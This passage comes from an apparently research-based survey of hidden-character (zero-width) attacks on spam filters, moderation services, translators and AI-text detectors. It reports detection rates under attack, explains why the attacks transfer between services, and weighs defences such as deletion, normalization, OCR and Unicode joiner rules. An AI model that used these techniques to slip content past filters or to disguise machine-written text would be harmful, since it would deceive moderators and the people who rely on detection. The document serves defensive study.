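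Most spam also needs a working link or phone number. The study protected both in its rules for visible changes but describes no such rule for hidden characters. Its delivery check covered how the messages looked but not whether their links opened. The links in the Z-WASP phishing emails of 2018 did work. A text-message spammer would have to leave the address intact, so the filter could still read it.

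The researchers told the developers about the weaknesses six months before publication and received no reply. The researchers also tested three online spam-checking services, but only with unaltered messages. SpamHunter missed 85% of the spam and OOPSpam missed 69%, so spammers would have little need for hidden characters against those two services.

The researchers added hidden characters only to spam, so their results do not show whether an app would flag an innocent message that contained them.

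### AI-text detectors in 2024

AI-text detectors score a text and flag it as machine-written if the score is above a threshold. Many are either likelihood detectors or trained classifiers. A likelihood detector uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is, since machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. A trained classifier learns the difference from examples labelled "human" and "machine".

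In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 detectors on a collection of more than six million machine-written texts from 11 language models. Four of the detectors were commercial services, which they queried in January 2024. One of their 11 attacks put a zero-width space in every gap between characters, much like applying Mask2 to the whole text.

Each detector's threshold was set so that it would wrongly flag 5% of unaltered human texts. The table gives the share of machine-written texts that each detector caught at that threshold.

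| Detector | Type | Unaltered | With zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | Commercial | 66.5% | 66.2% |
| ZeroGPT | Commercial | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Winston | Commercial | 71.0% | 25.0% |
| Originality | Commercial | 85.0% | 4.9% |
| GLTR | Likelihood | 62.6% | 97.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood | 73.6% | 98.9% |
| Binoculars | Likelihood | 79.6% | 99.1% |
| LLMDet | Likelihood | 35.0% | 27.1% |
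| RoBERTa base, trained on GPT-2 text | Classifier | 59.1% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa large, trained on GPT-2 text | Classifier | 56.7% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa base, trained on ChatGPT text | Classifier | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| RADAR | Classifier | 70.9% | 82.2% |

Dugan and colleagues write that the attack seems to make detectors label either everything or nothing as machine-written, and they leave the reason to future work. Six of the 12 detectors clearly fit this description, with results of 0% or above 97%, and Originality's 4.9% comes close.

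Winston's 25.0% may fit it too. The researchers set a separate threshold for each of eight kinds of text. Winston's thresholds were almost zero for news articles and research abstracts, and at least 0.06 for the other six. If Winston gave every altered text the same low score, such as 0.01, it would flag all the news articles and abstracts and nothing else, which is two of the eight kinds, or 25%.

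GPTZero is an exception. It caught 66.2% of the texts with zero-width spaces and the same share of those with homoglyphs, extra spaces or extra paragraph breaks. GPTZero probably cleaned the text first, so all four attacks left it with nearly the same input.

These commercial results are almost three years old, and the companies may have changed their detectors since. The table also covers only machine-written texts, so a detector that flagged every text would appear almost perfect.

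### Altering human texts as well

Shill and Nandi fixed this problem in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026) by making the same changes to human texts. They tested nine freely available detectors against the same 11 attacks, using 1,440 human and 720 machine-written texts from Dugan and colleagues' collection.

Each threshold was set using half of the unaltered human texts, at the score that only 1% of them exceeded. On the other half, the detectors wrongly flagged 1.1% on average. The thresholds therefore worked as intended on clean text, so a much higher rate on altered text must come from the attack.

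To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, they used a measure called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They calculated it in two ways:

one-sided = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

two-sided = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

S is the detector's score, H is the set of human-written texts, and M is the set of machine-written texts. The small "a" marks texts altered by the attack. Most earlier studies reported only the one-sided version.

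The one-sided and two-sided measures differ greatly for log-likelihood, the simplest likelihood detector. Its AUROC was 0.752 on unaltered texts. With zero-width characters, it rose to 0.996 on the one-sided measure, which made the detector look nearly perfect, but fell to 0.576 on the two-sided measure. Across all 99 combinations of detector and attack, detection appeared to improve in 22 on the one-sided measure, but in none did it improve significantly on the two-sided measure.

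The next table shows what zero-width characters did at the 1% threshold.

| Detector | Machine texts flagged, unaltered | Machine texts flagged, altered | Human texts flagged, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 95% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 23% | 79% | 81% |
| Binoculars | 74% | 80% | 62% |
| Lastde | 41% | 22% | 10% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 6% | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% | 3% | 0% |
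| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| RADAR | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| RoBERTa, trained on ChatGPT text | 23% | 0% | 0% |

Before the attack, Binoculars flagged machine-written texts about 74 times as often as human-written ones, so a flag was strong evidence of machine authorship. With hidden characters, it flagged 80% of machine-written texts and 62% of human-written ones, a ratio of only 1.3. Log-likelihood flagged human-written texts slightly more often than machine-written ones.

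In the 2024 test, the effect of zero-width spaces on RADAR depended on the threshold. They raised its detection rate from 70.9% to 82.2% when the threshold allowed 5% false positives, but reduced it from 24% to zero when the threshold allowed only 1%. The altered texts apparently scored higher than most unaltered human writing, but never as high as the top 1% of it.

Changing the language model inside a detector can affect its results even more. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of a text's actual words with that of the alternatives its language model would expect. With the model GPT-Neo, it flagged 2% of the altered human texts. When Shill and Nandi switched to a pair of Falcon models, the default in Fast-DetectGPT's code, it flagged 99.9%. Yet the Falcon version was the better detector on unaltered text, with an AUROC of 0.854 against 0.828 for the GPT-Neo version.

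When the tests were repeated on DetectRL, a collection with different subjects and language models, log-likelihood and log-rank flagged all 1,440 altered human texts. The Falcon version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 99%, and the GPT-Neo version flagged 1%. Other rates changed a good deal from the first collection, with Lastde's rising from 10% to 68% and Binoculars' falling from 62% to 31%. The results for those two detectors depend on the texts as well as the hidden characters.

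Zero-width characters are therefore an unreliable way to pass off machine-written text as one's own. They defeat RADAR but make log-likelihood far more likely to flag the text. Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms was more dependable. It lowered the detection rate of all nine detectors, including Binoculars' from 74% to 30%, and hardly ever made them flag human text as machine-written. Homoglyphs were as erratic as zero-width characters and made Lastde flag 71% of human texts. Paraphrasing the text with another model reduced detection by all nine, though only slightly for some.

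### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Log-likelihood averages how predictable each token is:

L = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability that the language model gave to the first token, and pₙ is the probability it gave to the last of the n tokens. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative when it is lower, so text with L closer to zero is more predictable and scores as more machine-like.

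When a text has a hidden character in every gap, the language model's input alternates between single letters and hidden characters. After a few repetitions, the model can probably predict each hidden character almost perfectly. These characters make up about half of the text, so they pull its average surprisal (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to the model) towards zero, no matter who wrote it. The single letters may also lower the average, since the next letter of a half-spelled word is often easier to predict than a whole new word.

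Suppose a person's text averages −3.0 per token, a machine's averages −2.0, and the detector flags anything above −1.8. After the attack, the letters average −1.5 in the person's text and −1.2 in the machine's, and the hidden characters −0.1 in both. The new averages are:

person: (−1.5 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.80

machine: (−1.2 − 0.1) / 2 = −0.65

Both texts now score well above the threshold, and their scores are almost the same. These numbers are invented, but Shill and Nandi measured a similar shift. If the original gap between the average human and machine scores is one unit, zero-width characters moved human texts 2.3 units towards "machine" and machine texts 1.4 units in the same direction, leaving a gap of only 0.1.

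A trained classifier doesn't have to respond this way, because it uses whatever patterns separated the two groups in its training examples. A text with a hidden character in every gap resembles neither group. All such texts may look alike to the classifier, get similar scores and fall on the same side of the threshold.

The label that altered text receives depends on the classifier. The RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers labelled every altered text as human-written in both studies, while the two trained on GPT-2's output labelled 99.9% of the altered machine-written texts as machine-written. The ChatGPT-trained model may do this because some of the human answers it learned from came from Reddit, where stray symbols are probably more common than in ChatGPT's answers, but neither study tested this. Because classifiers differ in this way, the contrast between likelihood detectors and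 classifiers in the 2026 results is a pattern among those nine detectors, not a general rule. Fast-DetectGPT is another exception, since it can err in either direction depending on the model it uses.

### Writers with stray hidden characters

People can unknowingly pick up hidden characters, for example by copying a quotation from a web page. Shill and Nandi give such accidental changes as a reason to test human texts. However, they put a hidden character in every gap, while a pasted quotation might bring in only two or three.

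A few stray characters would probably have the opposite effect on log-likelihood. The language model has no pattern to learn from, so each hidden character comes as a surprise and gets a very low probability. If a person's text has 300 tokens averaging −3.0, adding three hidden characters at −12 each changes the average to:

(300 × −3.0 + 3 × −12) / 303 ≈ −3.09

Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026) argue in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* that a few tokens with extreme scores can outweigh the evidence from the rest of a text. When they replaced 20% of each machine-written text with randomly placed human passages, the detection rate of the log-likelihood method fell from 62.6% to 9.2%. They did not test hidden characters.

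The 98% false-positive rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to a student who pastes in a quotation. It applies to a text with hidden characters throughout, which is unlikely to happen by accident in English. The effect on log-likelihood must change direction somewhere between a few hidden characters and that many, but neither study tested smaller numbers to find out where. This matters for Persian writers, who use the zero-width non-joiner regularly, though both studies used English texts.

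A writer who is wrongly flagged can ask for a second check with the hidden characters removed. Removing them brought log-likelihood's false-positive rate back down to 1%. But finding the characters could make a teacher more suspicious, because a student might have added them to disguise machine-written work. Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of AI-text detectors for discipline or punishment, partly because wrong accusations do so much harm.

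It is also unclear how often commercial detectors would make this mistake. Shill and Nandi tested none of them, and the 2024 results for GPTZero, Originality, Winston and ZeroGPT cover only altered machine-written texts.

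## Why the same altered text affects several services

In many tests so far, researchers had not tailored the altered text to the system it disrupted. Researchers say an attack transfers when text prepared on or for one system succeeds against another. There are two possible explanations for why attacks with hidden characters transfer, and they lead to different expectations about which services are at risk.

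### Similar models make similar mistakes

The usual explanation comes mostly from work on images. A classifier in effect divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, separated by decision boundaries. Models trained on similar examples for the same task tend to have similar boundaries, so a small change that pushes an input across one model's boundary often pushes it across another's.

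Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, used handwritten digits to measure how often an input altered to fool one model also fools others. They trained five models with each of five methods, giving every model in a group a different set of 10,000 images. They then altered digits until one model misclassified them and tested the other models on the same digits. With logistic regression, a simple linear method, more than 94% of the altered digits also fooled the other models in the group, compared with at least 49% for neural networks. Attacks also worked across methods, though less evenly. A decision tree misclassified 87% of the digits altered to fool logistic regression, while a neural network never misclassified more than 38% of any set.

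An attacker can attack a model they cannot inspect by training a substitute that imitates it, altering inputs until the substitute fails, and sending those inputs to the target. After sending 800 queries to each service, Papernot and colleagues made a classifier hosted by Amazon fail on 96% of altered inputs and one hosted by Google fail on 89%. They say the substitute and the target must perform the same task.

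Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what the success of such an attack depends on. A model's loss is a number that rises as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change to the input raises it fastest. If the attacker makes a change of size ε along the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by about:

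increase = ε × g × cos θ

Here g is the size of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1, and the attacker does as well as someone with full access to the target. At 60 degrees the increase is half as large, and at 90 degrees it is zero. If the substitute's loss would be very different after training on another sample of the same data, the attacker may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Simpler models have fewer such quirks and often make better substitutes.

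For text, the most thorough study is by Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They replaced words in film reviews and news items with synonyms and tested 63 classifiers. In one news item, changing "keep" to "preserve" and "President" to "Chairman" fooled all 63. They attribute such cases partly to training-data biases that the models share.

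They also changed one feature of the models at a time and compared the transfer rate with the rate between two copies of the same design. In one test on news items, changing the tokenization scheme shifted the rate by 28.6 percentage points, the architecture by 19.7, the word representations by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. Texts altered to fool a type of recurrent network fooled models from the BERT family 19% of the time, while texts altered to fool the BERT models fooled the recurrent network 36% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, while the others often relied on a few keywords.

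### A gap before the model

Hidden characters don't fit this account well. Demontis and colleagues assume the attacker knows how the target represents its input, such as the pixels of an image, and makes a small change within that representation. A hidden character can instead change how the text is divided into units. Shill and Nandi scored altered texts from 0 to 1 by the three-character runs they shared with the originals. Texts altered with synonyms scored 0.689, while texts with a zero-width character in every gap between characters scored 0.000, because every run of three then contains at least one hidden character. This comparison uses no model, so the damage exists before any decision boundary is involved.

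The other explanation is that the services share a gap in their preprocessing. They are built to process unbroken words, so if nothing removes the hidden characters, the model receives something other than the original word. Pajola and Conti borrow the term "transferable attack" from Papernot and colleagues, but their own theory is that the technique works because of this kind of preprocessing gap.

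If the preprocessing explanation is correct, an attacker should need neither queries nor a substitute model, because the altered text exploits no particular model. The same text should disrupt services that do different jobs, because the words are broken up before the model starts its task. The text should have no effect on a service that first deletes the zero-width characters, even if its model is identical to one that fails in another service.

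### Transfer without queries

Pajola and Conti used VADER to choose which words to alter, then inserted the characters in a fixed pattern. This affected eleven of the twelve services, eight of them heavily. VADER is rule-based rather than trained, so it has no learned boundary for the services to share. It also had much less influence on the attack than a substitute model normally does, since it determined which words were altered but not where in each word the characters went.

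The lack of queries isn't conclusive, however, because Demontis and colleagues also attacked targets without querying them, by training substitutes on separate data. VADER also helped, because the words it rates as negative are ones that any sentiment analyser is likely to depend on. To rule out word choice as an explanation, Pajola and Conti would have had to alter randomly chosen words as well.

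The tests of AI-text detectors come closer to ruling it out. Shill and Nandi put a hidden character in every gap, without choosing particular words or positions, and the results of all nine detectors changed substantially. Boucher remarked informally that one or two random attempts were usually enough, which also counts against it, though his remark covers other kinds of hidden change too.

### Transfer across tasks

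Pajola and Conti altered the tweets to make them look less negative, but the same tweets also produced different Italian translations and a different personality profile. A shared decision boundary is a poor explanation for the changed translations, because a translator has no boundary between "negative" and "positive" for a tweet to cross.

*Fact-Saboteurs* reports a similar effect inside a single fact-checking system. The attack was tuned against a classifier that judges whether evidence supports a claim, but it also interfered with the separate step that searches for evidence. The attack could use homoglyphs and other hidden changes as well as zero-width characters, so it is unclear which caused these effects.

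Search engines are also vulnerable, as Boucher and colleagues showed in *Boosting Big Brother*. An index can fail to match a word broken up by zero-width characters even if it uses no machine learning.

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019), which replaced letters with visible lookalikes, explained why attacks of this general type work so widely. The attacker needs to know about characters but nothing else about the language, so the method applies across languages, subjects and tasks. The twelve-service tests go further, because the same altered texts, not just the same method, disrupted different tasks.

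### Services that delete the characters

Amazon Comprehend's median score stayed the same while its three competitors' medians fell. Counting this as a success for the third prediction would be circular, because the main reason to think Comprehend deletes hidden characters is that its score didn't change.

The open models in *Bad Characters* are better evidence because their software can be inspected. Zero-width characters had no effect on the two models from the BERT family, and the usual BERT tokenizer deletes such characters by default. Boucher and colleagues consider it possible, but less likely, that the models learned to handle the characters from their training data. The models were not generally robust, as other hidden changes still caused errors. Splitting text into subwords does not explain the difference, because all five open models in the study do this and zero-width characters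 affected only two of them.

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* comes closest to a direct comparison. Two of its downloaded spam filters, maria_distilbert and maria_roberta, appear from their names to come from the same developer. The table shows the share of spam each one caught.

| Change to the message | maria_distilbert | maria_roberta |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| Extra letter | 79.6% | 86.0% |
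| Missing letter | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| Swapped letters | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Ordinary space inside a word | 65.8% | 58.7% |
| Visible lookalike, such as "0" for "o" | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| Replacement word | 79.8% | 76.0% |
| Hidden characters | 91.3% | 17.6% |

The two filters differ by at most about seven points on the visible changes, so they seem to have learned much the same thing about spam. With hidden characters, they differ by 74 points. Preprocessing would explain this gap if DistilBERT's tokenizer removes most of the hidden characters and RoBERTa's, which can represent any byte, keeps them. A shared decision boundary gives no reason to expect such a gap.

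The comparison has weaknesses. The study does not report what software ran each filter, maria_roberta's score on unaltered spam was suspiciously high, and the other BERT-based filters also lost some accuracy. The spam filter results therefore give the prediction only mixed support, although *Bad Characters* supports it well.

### Disruption and a chosen outcome

A shared gap explains why several services fail on the same altered text, but they fail in different ways because their models handle the broken words differently. For example, some AI-text detectors flagged nearly everything, while others flagged nothing.

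There is strong evidence that altered text that disrupts one model also disrupts others, but hardly any that text built to force a chosen output from one model will force it from another. Boucher and colleagues could often force a particular label by querying the model they were attacking, but they did not try the resulting texts on a second classifier. Their translation texts damaged the output of both Google's and Microsoft's services, but the search that produced those texts had aimed for any large change in the output, not a particular sentence.

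A large 2017 study of images by Liu and colleagues found the same difference, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). Attacks aiming for any error transferred easily to other models, but attacks aiming for a specific wrong label rarely produced that label on another model. The survey adds that this distinction disappears for classifiers with only two labels, because a spam filter that misjudges a spam message can only call it harmless.

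However, this applies only to errors, and disruption doesn't always cause them. With log-likelihood, hidden characters moved the scores of machine-written texts far towards the correct answer, so most of these texts failed to evade detection.

Zero-width characters probably help spammers and abusive commenters more reliably than they help someone disguising machine-written text. A filter that looks for suspicious words is likely to treat a message as harmless when it finds none, so hiding those words tends to help the attacker at every service that uses such a filter. Likelihood detectors, which are used to identify machine-written text, don't rely on a list of suspicious words.

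### Tokenizers, training data and lost words

Even where the preprocessing explanation fits, the evidence doesn't show exactly what the services have in common. They may use the same open-source software. Companies rarely disclose their tokenizers, but two services with the same tokenizer would break `fat$her` into the same pieces and might make the same mistake. In that case, the insertion positions chosen for one service would matter on the other. If the services share only a failure to remove hidden characters, almost any position inside a word should work.

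Pajola and Conti noticed that services from the same company sometimes behaved alike. IBM's became less reliable as the number of hidden characters rose, and both of Amazon's were fairly resistant. This could mean that a company's services share some preprocessing. But Google's and Microsoft's sentiment analysers did much worse than their toxicity detectors, so any software shared within either company didn't make the results similar.

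Services trained on similar data could fail on the same altered text. Ordinary English text seldom contains a zero-width space inside a word, so most models have had little chance to learn what one means there. RoBERTa's tokenizer can represent any byte, so the model's failure to spot a contradiction in an example from *Bad Characters* also depended on what it had learned. The 2020 survey cites work by Ilyas and colleagues suggesting that vulnerability can come from the data rather than from a particular model, which would explain why very different models fail on the same text. One could test this by training two copies of a model with the same tokenizer, one on text that includes hidden characters and one on text without them.

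The simplest possibility is that the services lose the most important words. Pajola and Conti describe their aim as "deleting" the negative parts of a tweet, and Yuan and colleagues found that many classifiers depend on a few keywords. If this fully explains the effect, the two explanations work together. The preprocessing gap hides a word such as "hate" from the models, and they fail in similar ways because they all rely on that word.

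The published scores suggest that the loss of altered words doesn't fully explain the effect on every service. If a service simply dropped those words, Mask1 and Mask2 would give a tweet the same score when applied to the same words. Google's sentiment analyser fits this, with the same median for both masks, but IBM's median was much lower with Mask2. Either Mask1's single hidden character left some of the words partly recognisable, or Mask2's character in every gap did additional harm.

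### The missing control

A simple control would help to separate these possibilities. For every altered text, the researchers would prepare a version without the targeted words and another with the same words visibly misspelled. They would then compare how far each version lowers the score:

drop = score of the original − score of the changed version

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Hidden characters and deletion cause similar, large drops | The service fails to recognise the altered words |
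| Deletion causes a large drop, hidden characters almost none | The service removes the characters or its model copes with them |
| Neither causes much of a drop | The chosen words hardly affect the score, so the test reveals little about hidden characters |
| Hidden characters cause a larger drop than deletion | The fragments or extra tokens do harm of their own |

Perspective's median score with one hidden character per negative word was 0.84. If deleting those words also gave 0.84, an attacker could probably do much better by altering more words, but if deletion gave 0.40, Perspective was resistant to the injection.

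The last result in the table is plausible because hidden characters add tokens as well as breaking up words. *NormDetect* (2026), a study of machine-written web text, reports that homoglyphs and zero-width spaces split a post into 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens. Deleting a word does not add tokens in this way.

Comparing a visible misspelling such as "haxte" with `ha$te`, where `$` marks the hidden character, would show whether the problem is specific to hidden characters. Researchers would first need to switch off any spelling correction. If "haxte" lowers the score as much as `ha$te`, the service has trouble with unfamiliar spellings in general, and the hidden character's only advantage is that readers can't see it. If "haxte" has little effect but `ha$te` has a large one, a gap in the cleaning step is a better explanation.

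*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* comes closest to this comparison, and its results differ between filters. An extra visible letter reduced ngadou_bert's detection rate from 94.1% to 56.6%, while hidden characters reduced it only to 90.6%. For mrm8488_bert, the extra letter raised the rate from 78.3% to 89.0%, perhaps because the filter treats misspellings as a sign of spam, but hidden characters lowered it to 55.6%. General trouble with misspelled words can't explain that drop. The comparison is only approximate because the researchers limited the visible changes to 500 common spam words and describe no such limit for the hidden ones.

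Testing the translators requires a different control, which the cross-test lacked. It would use randomly altered sentences with the same number of hidden characters as those prepared on the other service. If the random alterations did as much damage, a shared preprocessing gap would be enough to explain the transfer. If they did clearly less damage, the two translators must also have shared something more specific, such as a tokenizer or a dependence on the same words.

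## Defences and what they cost

A defence should give the model the same input whenever two texts look the same to a reader. Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, set out this aim in general terms. With R for the display, P for preprocessing and I for indexing, as in the condition for an attack, it becomes:

if R(x) = R(x′), then I(P(x)) = I(P(x′))

The easiest defence is to delete every zero-width character before analysing the text, which does almost no harm in English. But preprocessing should also keep texts distinct when they look different, and in some scripts a zero-width character changes both the look of a word and its meaning. In Persian, for example, deleting one can turn a word into another.

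### Deleting the characters

Pajola and Conti tested deleting the hidden characters on VADER, which had given the altered tweets a median negativity score of 0. After deletion, the scores had the same distribution as those of the original tweets. Pajola and Conti thought this remedy so simple and effective that they did not report results for the twelve commercial services. The test was easy, though, because they knew which characters to look for.

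Two studies from October 2026 give stronger evidence. Shill and Nandi cleaned their altered texts by deleting zero-width characters, replacing homoglyphs with ordinary letters, and then applying NFKC normalization. This restored 97% of the zero-width texts exactly, and the rest differed only because NFKC had also changed some of the original characters. With unchanged thresholds, all nine AI-text detectors again caught as much machine-written text as before the attack. The log-likelihood detector, which had wrongly flagged 98.5% of the altered human texts, flagged 1.0% after cleaning.

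In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI-text detector whose cleaning step deletes every character in Unicode's "format" category. They tested it on a hidden part of the collection by Dugan and colleagues, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. The detector caught 96.98% of the machine-written texts with zero-width spaces, exactly the same share as of unaltered ones. On two other collections, which contain no such tricks, AUROC and the detection rate were the same to four decimal places with and without the cleaning step, so it does not seem to make detection worse on ordinary English.

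Deletion works only on characters that the program looks for, and researchers' lists differ. Pajola and Conti listed 24, while Li, Eichler and colleagues found 130 that stayed invisible in their three test programs. Deleting a whole Unicode category requires no list but leaves gaps. Davis and colleagues point out that four Korean filler characters can be blank or invisible although Unicode classes them as letters, so a filter for format characters misses them. A filter based on Unicode's "default ignorable" property, which marks characters that software should normally not display, would cover the fillers too.

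A program must delete a zero-width space (U+200B) rather than replace it with an ordinary space, which is an easy mistake to make given the name. A lookup for "hate" fails on "ha te" just as it fails on the injected text, and collapsing repeated spaces afterwards doesn't help because each gap contains only one. Thai is an exception because writers may use U+200B to mark a real word boundary, which a space would preserve and deletion would lose.

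### Rejecting, flagging and comparing

A service can reject a text instead of cleaning it. Pajola and Conti suggest a filter that rejects any sentence containing non-printing characters. They also suggest limiting the characters an application accepts and raising an alert when an unlikely one appears. Rejection prevents altered text from reaching the model. Unlike silent deletion, an alert warns moderators that someone may be trying to evade them.

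Their claim that normal English sentences should not contain these characters is too strong, since an English comment may include a family emoji or a quotation copied from a web page, either of which can bring hidden characters with it. Rejecting such comments punishes people who have done nothing wrong and probably can't see the characters that caused the rejection. Flagging is milder and could take account of position, since a zero-width space inside "hate" is much more suspicious than a joiner between two emoji.

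Pajola and Conti also propose scoring each text twice, once as received and once after cleaning, and looking for a discrepancy:

gap = |F(x′) − F(P(x′))|

Their medians give a rough idea of how this would work. With one hidden character per negative word, Microsoft's sentiment analyser gave 0.24, against 0.95 for the original tweets, a gap of 0.71. Perspective's gap was only 0.11. An alarm set at 0.2 would go off for Microsoft's analyser but not for Perspective. Amazon Comprehend's median did not change, so the alarm would probably miss most attacks there, though they would also have done no harm.

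The second score adds to the bill only when cleaning changes the text, because otherwise one query is enough. A large gap between the scores shows that the hidden characters affected the result, but doesn't show who put them there or why. Pajola and Conti did not test the method, so its false alarm rate is unknown. The service can base its decision on the cleaned copy's score. The comparison is more useful for finding accounts that keep trying the attack.

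### Changing the model

Pajola and Conti recommend that future commercial services consider character-based models, because these resisted the attack better in their tests. The best of them, the recurrent network that drops unknown characters, was 81.5% accurate on ordinary tweets, almost three points below the 84.3% of the corresponding word-based network. Deleting the hidden characters from the text stops the attack without this loss of accuracy, and the recurrent network resisted the attack because it also removed those characters.

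Character-level input is not a general protection. CANINE, a text encoder from Google, takes code points as input instead of using a vocabulary of words. When Boucher and colleagues added up to five accent marks to the input of a question-answering model built on CANINE, the model's F1 score fell from 67.6 to 5.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. Accent marks are visible, so this result does not measure resistance to zero-width characters, but it shows that a character-level model can be very fragile.

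A developer can also train the model on altered texts. Mady and colleagues tested this separately from cleaning by training their detector on either raw or cleaned text, then testing it on either. The raw training text included examples of the attack. The table shows three of the four combinations.

| Training text | Text to be judged | Zero-width texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Raw | 1.12% |
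| Raw, with altered examples | Raw | 73.80% |
| Raw, with altered examples | Cleaned | 96.98% |

Training on altered text greatly improved results, but about a quarter of the texts were still missed. Cleaning the text before judging it closed the rest of the gap.

Mady and colleagues found that cleaning the training text as well can backfire. The collection contains each human article in its original form and in altered versions, and cleaning turns some of the altered versions back into exact copies of the original, which their program then discarded. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, so the model lost about a third of its examples and was trained on no hidden characters. If a later program failed to clean its input, the detector would have no other defence, and the result would be the 1.12% in the table.

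When the input was always clean, the choice of training text mattered much less. Across all types of attack, the detector caught 96.57% after training on raw text and 94.52% after training on cleaned text. This two-point difference is weak evidence, because Mady and colleagues trained each version only once, and retraining one version with different random starting points changed this rate by more than ten points. The difference between 1.12% and 73.80% is far too large to explain this way. But the altered training examples came from the same collection as the test, so the 73.80% may not hold for an attacker who uses other characters or another pattern.

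For applications that have to keep the characters, *Bad Characters* recommends giving each one its own vocabulary entry. The model then receives a token it can learn about instead of an unknown token, but the word is still split, and the model needs training examples to learn that the pieces of `ha$te` mean "hate". RoBERTa was vulnerable even though its vocabulary covers every byte.

### Reading the text from a picture

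A more general defence discards the stored characters. The service renders the text as an image, reads it back with optical character recognition (OCR), and gives the result to the model. A zero-width character that leaves no mark in the image won't appear in the OCR output. The method also requires no list of characters and no retraining.

*Bad Characters* tested OCR on the 500 altered texts produced for each kind of attack on Facebook's English–French model. OCR stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. But it also lowered the BLEU score for unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because the OCR program sometimes misread ordinary text. This drop in quality would affect all text from every user, while an attack might occur in one text out of thousands. A better OCR program would reduce the drop.

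Drawing text as an image is also difficult. Boucher and colleagues explain that the image has a fixed size, so the service has to cut long texts into pieces. A cut through a letter makes it unreadable, and the edge of an image can look like a space between words. The service must also choose a font and handle control characters, right-to-left text and every script its users write in.

Attackers can adapt to OCR by making changes that show up in the image. Boucher and colleagues used a search program to add small accent marks to English text. With OCR in front of it, IBM's toxicity classifier labelled 87.6% of unaltered comments correctly, but only 31.8% once each had up to five marks. Two marks were enough to push accuracy below 50%. A translation model that reads images directly, without OCR, also did badly. But at least 80% of 194 survey participants correctly judged whether each of 12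 altered sentences was toxic.

These marks are visible, so a moderator would notice them. The result does not weaken OCR's record against zero-width characters, but it undermines the hope that OCR would make cleaning unnecessary. Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining accent marks before drawing the text, a cleaning rule that itself harms text in languages that use those marks.

OCR software can itself add hidden characters to its output. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a tampered OCR model that does this when the image contains a small patch chosen by the attacker. The attacker must first tamper with the model and then supply the image, and a commenter can't supply the image if the service draws it. Companies that scan documents sent by strangers are in greater danger, but they can delete zero-width characters from the OCR output before passing it on.

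### What blanket deletion does to other languages

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example of the problem. A sequence of six letters means "names", but with a zero-width non-joiner between the fourth and fifth letters, it means "a letter". The two words look different because the non-joiner breaks the link between those letters. In the notation used above, R(x) ≠ R(x′), but deletion makes P(x) = P(x′). Deleting the character as a defence could therefore cause a translator to turn "a letter" into "names".

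The Consortium gives similar examples from Indic scripts. In Malayalam, the word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner. In Sinhala, the name "Sri Lanka" contains both an ordinary space and a zero-width joiner. The name is still legible without the space, but without the joiner its first word takes an unacceptable form.

Deleting zero-width joiners splits a four-person family emoji into four separate people. This probably wouldn't change a toxicity detector's result, but it is more likely to affect translation, which has to reproduce the emoji in its output.

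A website can avoid part of this damage by cleaning only the copy that it sends for checking and publishing the original. Persian readers then see the correct spelling, but the model still has to understand the cleaned copy. It might, if its developers deleted the non-joiners from its training text in the same way, because context would often distinguish "names" from "a letter". It is less likely to understand it if it learned from correctly spelled Persian. The studies by Shill and Nandi and by Mady and colleagues used only English texts, so the apparent lack of a drawback in their results does not extend to Persian. Mady and colleagues leave open whether their cleaning would work for other scripts.

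Davis and colleagues suggest that code-checking tools could require programmers to write most format characters as visible codes, with exceptions for some, including parts of emoji. But they insist that nobody should apply this rule to ordinary text, which needs such characters to display properly.

### Letting joiners stay where they do something

A program can check the neighbouring characters to decide whether to keep each joiner, rather than deleting or keeping them all. The Unicode Consortium has defined three rules for this. Two involve the virama, a sign in Indic scripts that removes the vowel a consonant otherwise carries.

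| Rule | Character | Where it may stay |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Non-joiner | Between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian |
| A2 | Non-joiner | After a letter with a virama and before another letter |
| B | Joiner | After a letter with a virama, unless a dependent vowel sign follows |

The rules remove the hidden character in `ha$te` if it is a joiner or non-joiner. None of the three conditions holds, because Unicode does not treat Latin letters as connecting and English has no virama. The non-joiner in the Persian word for "a letter" meets rule A1 and stays. This is close to what a text service needs, because the rules mostly keep a joiner where it changes the appearance of the word. An attacker who inserts a non-joiner at one of those places in Persian visibly breaks a link between letters.

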